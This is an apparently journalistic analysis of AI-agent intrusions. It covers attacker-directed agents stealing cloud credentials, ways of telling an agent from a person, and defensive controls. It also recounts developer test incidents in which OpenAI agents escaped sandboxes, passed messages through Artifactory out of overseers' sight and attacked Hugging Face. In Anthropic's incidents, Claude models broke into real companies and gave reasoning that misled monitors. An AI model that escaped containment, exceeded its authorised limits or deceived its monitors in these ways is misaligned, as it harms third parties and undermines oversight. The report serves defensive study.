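Clark does not say whose servers these were either. The server attacked on 29 May was probably a decoy, because someone, presumably Sysdig, had planted text in its replies to see how the attacker would react. If so, no company lost secrets in that attack, and Sysdig may have deliberately created the weaknesses the attacker exploited. The server attacked on 10 May could also have been a decoy, or it could have belonged to a customer, since Sysdig sells software that monitors customers' machines.

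### Google's six-hour case

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes the largest of these thefts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* (2026), investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced it to an attacker who was apparently after money.

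The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. They then gave an AI coding chatbot a prompt and a set of instruction files to set up agents that scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials. CyberInsider reports that the agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without continuous human input, and took thousands of third-party credentials. Because the agents ran in the victim's cloud, their traffic appeared to come from an ordinary company. The six hours include planning and building the system as well as the theft, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

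CyberInsider and SiliconANGLE don't say how the attacker got into the cloud account or how many of the stolen credentials worked. Reports also differ on who the attacker was. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* names TeamPCP, the criminal group whose label appeared in the Trivy malware. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) discusses TeamPCP separately and, like SiliconANGLE, does not name this attacker. SecurityWeek may have merged two of Google's findings.

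Google also found an attacker's server that was open to the internet. It ran an agent-based system called Recon, whose control panel could sort and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, according to CyberInsider. An attacker with that many secrets has to work out what each one gives access to, as do the companies GitGuardian sells its agents to.

### Two investigations by Unit 42

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated the network of a ransomware victim and heard from the attacker during negotiations. Its report *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* says the attacker entered through a public programming interface. AI agents then mapped the company's internal services and searched its source repositories for tokens and passwords.

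Some of those tokens gave access to the system where the company kept its secrets, including master administrator credentials. The attacker also ran unauthorised jobs in the build pipeline to extract cloud keys. The attacker tried to add a back door to the company's cloud configuration files but failed because the company had protected the branches that held them. The attack took less than ten hours. At the end, an agent wrote the company an 80-page report on the company's security.

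In another campaign, which Unit 42 reported on 30 July 2026, the agent mistakenly exposed its own records by starting a file server in its home directory that let anyone read the files, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*. The attacker, a Chinese speaker using the names knaithe and KnYuan, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek in the open-source agent framework Hermes and sent it orders over Telegram. After a single instruction, the agent compared published flaws by severity and by how widely people used each product, then chose a new target.

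The agent was better at choosing targets than at breaking into them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that its attack on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, failed. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, some by hand, and Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*. Unit 42 credits the confirmed results to the manual work, so even this agent, the best documented in these cases, has no confirmed autonomous intrusions.

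### How observers recognise an agent

Speed alone is weak evidence that an attacker is using an AI agent. Spreading requests over many IP addresses is weak evidence too, and Clark accepts that sophisticated scripts also do this. On 10 May, 12 requests for secrets came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, but the attacker was sending them through a Cloudflare service that changes the address automatically.

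Clark also argues that no person could have been typing on the gateway, because the commands came from six addresses less than a second apart. Elsewhere in the same article he puts the interval at ten seconds, and eight sessions in 113 seconds is an average of one every 14 seconds. Somebody pasting in commands written by a chatbot could probably have worked at that pace.

Adaptation is better evidence against a fixed script, but skilled people adapt too. The attackers in the Amazon account tried another user after finding that adminGH was not an administrator, a choice that either a person or an agent could have made.

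Speed and adaptation together are stronger evidence of an AI agent than either is alone. On 10 May, the attacker asked the database for a list of its tables and eight seconds later requested the contents of one called "credential". Eight seconds is quick for a person who has to read the list before typing the next request. A script could be that fast, but its author would have had to plan for a database they had never seen.

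Clark instead thinks the agent guessed the table's name. His reasons are that nothing on the gateway identified the application and that the tables the agent requested resemble Langflow's, except that Langflow has no "credential" table. But the agent could have gotten the name from the list without guessing.

Traces of generated text show that a model wrote something, but not that it directed the attack. A script from the November attack fetched code from a GitHub repository that does not exist, which Brucato and Clark reasonably take to be a model's invention. They also point to account numbers that did not belong to the victim. Two of these were digits in ascending and descending order, like the samples in programming manuals, and a careless person could have copied them. The attackers named one session "claude-session", but a person could have chosen that name. Nearly all of these traces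 would look the same if a person had asked a chatbot for code and run it by hand.

The commands of 10 May included a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". They also printed dividing lines between results, which help a program split up the output. Clark argues that the comment would serve no purpose in a script, and that a person would have no reason to add the dividers. This is reasonable, but a chatbot can include both in commands it writes for a person. Brucato and Clark expect invented details to become rarer as models improve. Attackers who read such analyses can also remove or fake the other traces.

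The planted text of 29 May was a more direct test. It was in a part of an error message that a person would probably skip, and it pointed to another address on the server, which the visitor then requested. This is good evidence that a program was reading everything the server returned. It does not quite prove that the program was a language model, because some web crawlers also follow every address they find. The test can also miss agents. Claude ignored hostile instructions at ambient-code and Datadog, and an attacker's agent that was equally careful would not have requested the address.

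Evidence from the attacker's side is stronger. The Hermes agent's records included its reasons for choosing a target. In the ransomware case, Unit 42 found files that agents had used to pass information to one another, and signs of calls to several AI models at once. Without those files and signs, the attacker's own statement would be weak evidence, because an extortionist benefits from seeming formidable.

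A model's developer may see more than any of these investigators. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share of the work in the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its service. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and got into only a few. But attackers can avoid a developer's scrutiny by running a model themselves. According to The Hacker News, Google suspects a group linked to China of installing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in its victims' clouds.

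### What people did in each case

| Case | Time taken | What the observer could see | The human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon account, November 2025 | 8 minutes to administrator; 1 hour 51 minutes in all | Victim's cloud log | Unclear |
| Notebook to database, 10 May 2026 | 69 minutes, about 20 of them active | Recorded commands | Possibly the break-in and the transfer of credentials |
| Notebook to cluster, 29 May 2026 | Not given | Recorded commands and a response to planted text | None identified |
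| Google's case, second quarter of 2026 | Under 6 hours | Incident investigation | Wrote the prompt and supplied instructions; probably broke in |
| Ransomware case | Under 10 hours | Victim's network and negotiations | Set the aims and made the important decisions |
| DeepSeek campaign | Not given | The agent's own records | Gave orders and carried out the confirmed break-ins |

Observers who had only the intruder's commands could identify little or no human work, while those who had the attacker's files or statements found a good deal of it. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be easy to explain, because a person who reads an agent's results and tells it what to do next leaves no trace on the victim's machines. The blank entries are therefore not evidence of full autonomy.

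Sysdig's descriptions of the attacks are more cautious than its headlines. Clark calls the 10 May attack the first agent-driven intrusion that Sysdig had captured, so the company evidently did not count the November attack as one, although it had published that case three months earlier. He also limits the claim to what happened after the break-in. The November evidence supports little beyond the conclusion that AI wrote some of the code.

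The ransomware attack can more reasonably be called an autonomous intrusion, even though a person set its goal. Unit 42 says the attacker left "tactical execution" to agents that revised their plans as they went. In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls it a human-directed intrusion in which AI handled delegated work. The two descriptions are compatible. Google's case can probably be called autonomous too, at least for the thefts that followed the first break-in.

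Google said in September that it had not seen full autonomy, but summaries of its statement differ on what that meant. SiliconANGLE reports that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reports a narrower claim, that Google knew of no attacker who had automated everything from finding a zero-day to exploiting it. The narrower claim fits better with Google's description of agents that scanned and stole for hours with little help.

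### Old techniques at a lower cost

None of these attacks is known to have needed a new technique. Brucato and Clark say the route to administrator rights in the Amazon account was already documented, and Clark says the same of the methods for escaping the container on 29 May. Unit 42 found no new zero-day in the ransomware case. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the six-hour campaign important for its speed and independence, not its methods. In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also described attackers whose agents used standard tools.

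AI can also help create new attacks. Larsen writes in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that his team at Google found a criminal using a zero-day exploit that the team believes AI helped develop. OpenAI's agents also found and used zero-days during their escape from testing. Cloud attackers probably use old techniques because they seldom need new ones while companies leave keys in public storage and servers unpatched.

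The evidence that AI agents made these attacks faster is weaker than the headlines suggest, because none of the investigators had a matching attack by people to compare with. Unit 42 estimates that several human teams would have needed about two weeks to do what the ransomware attacker did in ten hours. This expert estimate is probably right that people would have been slower, but it is based on a single attack. Eight minutes is also less remarkable because the route was already known, and someone with a prepared script could have been faster.

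According to Clark, agents have done more to reduce the time and money an attack takes than to change what an attacker can do. A script's author has to spend time adapting it to each new kind of target, whereas an agent can work out the differences as it goes, and its user pays only for running the model. This fits Google's case, where one attacker worked at a scale that ITPro says is more typical of larger groups. Three confirmed successes in more than 460 attempts would be a poor return for a team of skilled people, but may be acceptable to someone who can leave an agent to search for the next target.

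Agents also reduce the work it takes attackers to keep access to a system. In the ransomware case, the agents set up overlapping ways back in, including through SSH keys, cloud identities and the build pipeline. Intruders have long done this by hand, but Unit 42 notes that agents make it easier to maintain and test many such routes at once.

The ransomware attacker used stolen cloud keys to run later stages of the attack on the victim company's own AI services, so the company paid for the computing and the traffic blended in with its normal use. This is the closest these cases come to a new tactic, although it is still the theft of computing power with a stolen key.

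The attacker in Google's case built a set of agents from a chatbot and instruction files, but attackers no longer have to assemble such systems themselves. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was giving advice on intrusions that used ready-made frameworks, including the one in Microsoft's case. On 16 November, the next edition of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

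## Controls that prevent credential recovery or limit its damage

The agents in these attacks mostly used known techniques, so the main defences are known too. Some of those defences were already in place and stopped an agent until it found a route they did not cover.

### Keeping credentials out of images

Supplying Baseten's GitHub token as one of Docker's temporary build secrets would have kept it out of the build history, but not necessarily out of the image. According to Cornelißen, the build step also saved the token in a settings file.

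HashiCorp recommends separate build stages or a secret manager. With separate stages, the developer does the work that needs the key in a temporary image, then copies only the finished program into a new one. For the restaurant's booking service, the key to the private package store would stay in the temporary image. This fails if the developer copies a whole directory that contains the key. The build machine may also keep the temporary image, and an intruder could find the key there.

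A secret manager, such as the one HashiCorp sells, stores credentials and gives them to programs on request, including those a finished service needs while it runs, such as the database password. But an intruder who takes over a program can make the same requests. On 19 July, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own secret-management service.

### Scanning before publication

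GitHub tokens have a recognisable format, so a scan that included the build history would very likely have caught Baseten's token before publication. A company also has to scan the images it has already published, since Baseten's image was three years old. HashiCorp advises removing unused images, which leaves fewer for outsiders to search.

A scan can miss passwords that have no standard format. The scanner also runs inside the pipeline, often with access to the pipeline's secrets. In March 2026, the altered version of Trivy stole credentials from the pipelines that ran it as a security check. Companies can reduce this risk by running the scanner in a separate job that holds no publishing or cloud credentials.

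### Revoking what has leaked

Deleting an image does not delete the copies that other people have downloaded, so the owner has to revoke the credential. Baseten's token still worked for hours after the registry became private. The Hugging Face keys in the agents' public links stopped working once the company revoked them, even though the links stayed up.

Revocation has to cover everything the intruder obtained or created. The second Trivy attack was possible because Aqua had missed some credentials after the first. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created in Artifactory. If they had only replaced the stolen credentials, those accounts would presumably have kept working.

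Revoking credentials also doesn't fix the flaw that let the intruder in. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI discovered that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory. It revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable and stopped giving new test workloads a shared login. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were using a different flaw in it to reach the internet.

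### Short-lived keys against a fast agent

A key that expires limits the damage even if nobody notices the leak, but how much depends on how quickly the attacker acts. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents uploaded their first image with the Organization 1 login 45 minutes after finding it.

Suppose a key leaks at a random moment in its life, an agent finds it immediately, and nobody revokes it. If the agent needs 45 minutes before it can use the key, a one-hour key has a 25 percent chance of still working, because it must have leaked in the first 15 minutes of its life. The last column repeats the calculation for an agent that needs five minutes, about as long as the agent in Microsoft's case took from starting its search to taking data.

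| Key | Access left after 45 minutes, if the key leaks when new | Chance it works after 45 minutes | Chance it works after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | Until somebody revokes it | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| One-day | 23 hours 15 minutes | 97 percent | Over 99 percent |
| One-hour | 15 minutes | 25 percent | 92 percent |

A key that expires after a day barely hinders an agent that finds it immediately, and one that expires after an hour stops the faster agent only about one time in twelve. But many leaks go unnoticed for much longer than a day, and an agent that finds a key two days after the leak can use it only if it never expires. Even a one-day limit would have made Baseten's token useless to Strix. It would probably also have stopped agents from using the logins they found in pastes and datasets, although OpenAI does not say how old those logins were.

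Expiry does not stop an intruder who can keep requesting new credentials. At Hugging Face, an agent running code on a node could get new temporary credentials when the old ones expired. According to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), the service-account tokens the agents requested lasted 24 hours, which was long enough for most of what they did next.

Docker notes that short-lived credentials can expire in the middle of a long task, and that teams are tempted to loosen a control until their agents work again.

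### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions help no matter how fast the attacker is. On 9 July, agents obtained, without logging in, Artifactory tokens valid for a year, but OpenAI reports that their later attempts to use them to gain administrator rights failed. They became administrators four days later only by exploiting another zero-day. In their 2023 guidance on build pipelines, NSA and CISA recommend restricting permissions and minimising long-term credentials.

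At Hugging Face, the storage component's excessive permissions let it create pods anywhere in the cluster, and one Secret held 136 keys. Splitting that Secret would have forced the agents to find and read many objects instead of one, but it would not have helped once they were cluster administrators, who can read every Secret.

A credential also has to allow whatever its owner needs it for. The token stolen from Cline was for publishing packages, and even a narrower one limited to Cline's own package would have let the attacker release the altered version.

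### Protecting signing keys

Short token lifetimes and narrow permissions do not protect against a stolen signing key, like the one the agents found in a Kubernetes Secret at Hugging Face, because whoever holds the key can sign new tokens with any claims they choose. Encrypting the Secret on disk would not have protected the key because, as trackr.live explains, the cluster decrypts a Secret for anyone with permission to read it.

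It is better to keep the key in a service that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. The agents of 19 July could not then have found a copy of OpenAI's Artifactory key in storage and used it. An intruder who controls a program with permission to request signatures can still get tokens signed, so trackr.live recommends placing a second program between that program and the signing service to check who each token is for, what it allows and how long it lasts.

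Replacing a stolen signing key may not take effect immediately. Services that check tokens often keep a local list of trusted keys, and they accept tokens signed with the old key until they refresh that list. According to trackr.live, some services refresh only after several hours, and most companies have never written down how long theirs take.

### Checking the origin of images

A digest is a fingerprint of an image's contents, so it always identifies the same image, even if someone moves the image's tag to a different one. OpenAI's agents had stored their own image in Artifactory under a trusted name. A machine that requested the trusted image by its digest would have rejected theirs because the contents did not match. Likewise, pipelines that referred to trivy-action by commit hash would have kept running the old code when the attacker moved the version tags.

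A digest confirms only that the contents match the version someone chose, so it does not help if that version is malicious. Homebrew's bot picked up the malicious Trivy release within hours, and a bot that updates digests automatically would do the same. Docker recommends scanning and reviewing updates before using them. Even a short delay would have helped with the package that Claude published on PyPI, which was available for only about an hour.

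A signature shows who approved an image or package, but it protects only machines that require one. npm did not require signatures, so it installed the malicious Nx versions. Signatures also fail when an intruder controls the signing pipeline. If someone had merged the agents' change at Hugging Face, the resulting software could have carried a genuine signature.

According to trackr.live, Hugging Face says that a policy restricting what its pipeline may run blocked malicious edits to its build scripts. The policy was only partly effective, because the pipeline still ran some of the agents' code, which sent out a signal. noze reports that after the attack, Hugging Face compared its published images and packages with their expected digests and found that they matched, so users did not have to replace them.

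### Limiting what a worker or agent can reach

Network limits blocked agents at several points, but they found another way each time. Elastic, a security software company, reports that Hugging Face's list of permitted addresses blocked the agents' first attempts to reach the cloud service that issues node credentials. They then read files on the worker instead. When Hugging Face's network blocked direct outbound traffic, noze says, the agents sent it through a relay on Hugging Face's own hosting service.

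In a similar, earlier incident at OpenAI on 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its test environment and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory, which it was allowed to use. Limiting an agent to a list of permitted services therefore doesn't contain it if it can get out through any one of them.

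Hugging Face afterwards blocked containers from reaching the service that issues node credentials. This would have stopped the agents from acting as the node in the way they did, but it would not have protected the credentials already in the worker's settings. Hugging Face has also introduced stricter rules on which containers its clusters accept, and such rules could have stopped the pod that gave the agents full control of a node. Banning containers from accessing Docker's control interface would have blocked the escape that Sysdig recorded on 29 May.

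Another option is to let an agent use a credential without seeing it. Docker's article describes its author's own setup, in which a separate program holds the login, accepts a fixed set of requests and passes back the results. The agent cannot leak or reuse the login, but it can still make harmful requests if the program allows them.

A person cannot practically approve every action at this speed. Docker calculates that 30 seconds of review for each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would take 147 hours, longer than the intrusion itself. It suggests requiring approval only for actions that are destructive, unusual or affect outside systems. Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, acknowledges that its products would not fix a vulnerable service that an agent is allowed to use.

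### Changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the intrusion, OpenAI first cut off all outbound network access for the research system that had run the tests. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the virtual machine and another around the cluster. The cluster controls matter because agents had already broken out of a test environment into the machine hosting it. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific tasks.

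OpenAI is also adding decoys, using its own models to search for weaknesses, and extending automated monitoring of models' written reasoning and actions. When the monitoring system flags something, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. That could be too slow for a theft in progress, since agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to their message board 26 minutes after obtaining the worker's settings. OpenAI is working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

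Anthropic's problem was simpler because its models never had to break out of the test environment. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that it had largely relied on that environment being set up correctly. In April, Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

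Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use environments without internet access by default. Partners must keep the model's access keys outside the environment and check the setup before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under supervision and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Checking the setup would probably have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. Removing impossible tasks would have given OpenAI's agents much less reason to look elsewhere.

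Some tests need internet access, however. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it access. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside its permitted limits.

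Partners must also state which systems are off limits, as an instruction rather than a description of the environment. Anthropic has some evidence that this helps. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. When researchers restarted the model at points during the attack, it continued to act against the company in about 69 percent of attempts. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 percent, and most of those attempts involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

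Written limits may work less well on other models. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their instructions and attacked it anyway.

### The developers' tests of their own safeguards

Both companies have tested whether their safeguards would have caught the incidents. These are the developers' own results, on cases they already knew about.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been enough time to stop the attack if staff had acted on the alert. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the system produces, which affects how seriously staff would take its alerts. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

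Anthropic tested the classifiers that screen its public models for hacking. They would have blocked its first three incidents almost immediately, because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when they were given only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of the steps in each incident, and one flag is enough to end a session. But a hacking test cannot run with these classifiers turned on, so the result is better evidence of the protection in public products than of the safety of future tests.

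The same kind of safeguard can also obstruct defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the data outside the company.

Two of Anthropic's other safeguards gave mixed results. One, auto mode, is part of its coding product and checks each action before the agent takes it. The other, an offline monitor, reads the record afterwards, so it can reveal an attack but not prevent it.

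| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66 percent | Flagged about 1 percent of actions; would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name | 55 percent | Flagged about 50 percent of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model breaks into outside systems | 7 percent | Would have flagged it, but probably only because the model noted the harm it had caused |

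Blocking about half of the actions could be enough if the model stops trying after a block. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the company once blocked, but Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. Anthropic expects that auto mode would still have stopped Mythos 5, partly because it asks for the user's approval after three refusals in a row. Anthropic did not test this thoroughly, and a user who routinely clicks "approve" would remove that protection. Auto mode did worst with the internal research model, possibly because the attack looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow.

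The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's repeated written claims that its environment was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1 percent to about 50 percent. In the internal research model's case, however, the monitor flagged nothing when the reasoning was removed. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents, but would probably have produced more false alarms.

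Anthropic has also built a classifier that watches for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company says the classifier reliably catches the behaviour seen in these incidents, but gives no detection rate. Since Anthropic built it in response to these incidents, a better test would be an escape its designers had not seen.

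## How unnoticed intrusions came to light

OpenAI and Anthropic could test their safeguards on past incidents because they had kept records of what their agents did. But Anthropic held some of those records for months before searching them for intrusions, and OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before they learned that their agents had attacked another company.

### Early warnings at OpenAI

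The earliest trace of the problem that OpenAI has found is a stray file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent left another file there after failing to reach the internet. Its task was to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not open. Four days later, an agent whose task depended on a missing protein file wrote a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given its agents a shared Artifactory login, so they could do this without exploiting a software flaw.

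Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using this message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been. OpenAI does not say what the team did about it. The attack on Hugging Face came more than six weeks later.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert that something in the research environment was scanning machines for open network ports. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym hacking test. They also worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

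OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the scanning may have looked like a normal part of the test. But OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, and the responders already knew that the agents were communicating. The monitoring worked on this occasion, but the alert was misinterpreted.

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. During the recovery, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs that had been added to let agents run commands. The agents had controlled the service for about nine days.

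OpenAI took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it, but the incident-response leaders did not know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered. The responders of 27 June had known about the board, but that information evidently did not reach the leaders. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new board the next day.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. METR examined neither the incidents in training nor OpenAI's own investigation, so this account rests mainly on OpenAI's word. The account is fairly credible because the company had little reason to invent such mistakes.

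### Hugging Face's detection and analysis

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. Its monitoring uses a language model to separate real security signals from everyday noise, and Hugging Face says a combination of signals pointed to an intruder. The agents had first obtained data from one of its machines early on Saturday, 11 July, and their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon.

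The company's disclosure does not include the exact time of the alert. The company says the intruder moved through its clusters over a weekend. It also says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. Slower weekend cover may therefore have given the agents extra time.

The agents also caused little damage that would have drawn attention. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that when they called cloud functions that could destroy data or machines, they asked for a simulation instead of the real action. At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory had caused an outage that staff had to investigate.

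Most of the intruder's actions had failed, but investigators still had to separate them from those that had done damage. The AI agents that Hugging Face used to read its log also listed the credentials involved and identified decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The safeguards on commercial models had blocked Hugging Face's first attempt at this analysis because they could not distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. The company advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run on their own machines and to check it before they need it, though it says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the analysis, but a smaller company without the hardware to run a large model might have had no quick alternative.

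Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not yet know which model the agents used, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. The attack came mainly from an unreleased model that its developer was testing, a possibility the disclosure did not mention.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

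OpenAI evidently did not yet suspect its own agents on 17 July, when it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests from Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. They began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read the secrets in OpenAI's secret-management service, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials.

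On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that it had already revoked some, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026), which recounts OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI says Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials while responding to its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the Organization 1 account. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role the next day.

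OpenAI recognised its part in the attack nine days after its agents first got data from a Hugging Face machine, and three months after the first stray file. Other agents attacked OpenAI itself on 19 July, which led responders to the files. Without that attack, it might have taken longer.

Even then, OpenAI had trouble finding every copy of the models involved. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the internal research model's family had stopped. But they found another version, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July.

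### Anthropic's searches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. Anthropic says it began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Six of those runs had led to unauthorised access, four of them at the same company.

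Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by the time of its report had noticed nothing, although the earliest incidents dated from April. PyPI had removed the malicious package involved in one of these incidents, but Anthropic learned what its model had done only from its own records.

Anthropic considered the effects of the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious. In four runs, the model failed to break into its fictional target, found the web application of a real company with nearly the same name, and attacked that instead. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

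In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 downloaded users' e-mail addresses, deleted an account and read chat histories. It stopped only when the company's server no longer responded. Anthropic also reports that the model found test accounts that other AI instances had probably left on the system. The accounts could have come from the other three runs or from another developer's test.

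The incident with the internal research model began when its target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and reached the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. It then attacked machines at neighbouring addresses, which it took for other contestants' targets, and broke into one. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic at first wrote that the model had broken into several machines, but corrected this in September.

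In July, Anthropic contrasted its "proactive review" with what had happened at OpenAI. The description is partly fair, since no victim had complained to Anthropic, but the records had been available for months and Anthropic searched them only after another developer's models had broken into a company. Anthropic also acknowledges that monitoring the tests as they ran could have revealed the problem sooner. Its models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each of the runs involved.

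Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to find the relevant records, missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff discovered this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. One of the missed transcripts, from a January 2026 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, recorded a fourth incident.

That model had accidentally given its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable. It realised it could no longer do the task and tried to end the run, but a fault in Anthropic's test software stopped the command from working. It tried to end the run seven more times. It also found an outside organisation's machine and used a password from a file there to become an administrator. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended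 when the model used up its text allowance.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of helper agents. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

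Finding the fourth incident again is a useful check, because the first search had missed it. But four incidents are a small test of a search this large. The second stage could also have missed a case, because Anthropic's tests found that a model's claims to be in a simulation can mislead an AI monitor. The result does not rule out less serious cases, which Anthropic did not count.

### How Anthropic revised its explanation

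On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend). Anthropic thought that Claude, given its instructions, had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

Anthropic later concluded that the biased reasoning and recklessness of Mythos 5 were also present, to varying degrees, in the other incidents. The incidents could not have happened without the open internet connection, but it no longer seemed enough to explain them.

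The original explanation fits Opus 4.7 worst, because the model recognised that the company was real. When researchers paused copies of the model during the attack and asked about this, 89 percent of the answers identified the company as real. In 75 percent of answers to another question, the model described its access to the system as authorised, apparently because the company's name matched the exercise. When researchers then asked who had given permission, the model acknowledged every time that it had none. It could therefore recognise the problem when questioned, but almost never raised it unprompted.

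In the July account, the internal research model was the only one of the three to stop after recognising a real target. Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave more appropriately. Anthropic later restarted the model repeatedly from the point where it had stopped, letting it take up to ten more actions each time. The model backed away in only 5.5 percent of these attempts, so its original restraint may have been luck.

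Other experiments suggest a simpler remedy, which is to let the model end an impossible task without penalty. When the internal model had this option, it used it every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. The Opus 4.6 version had also been inclined to stop. A working exit would probably have prevented the incidents with these two models, though not the one with Opus 4.7, whose intended target was still available.

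Anthropic says its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It published within a week of starting the review, which benefited the affected organisations. But early explanations of why a model acted are much less reliable than early accounts of what it did. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents.

### An alert at the UK AI Security Institute

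The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) detected unauthorised behaviour while its tests were still running. The behaviour started on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

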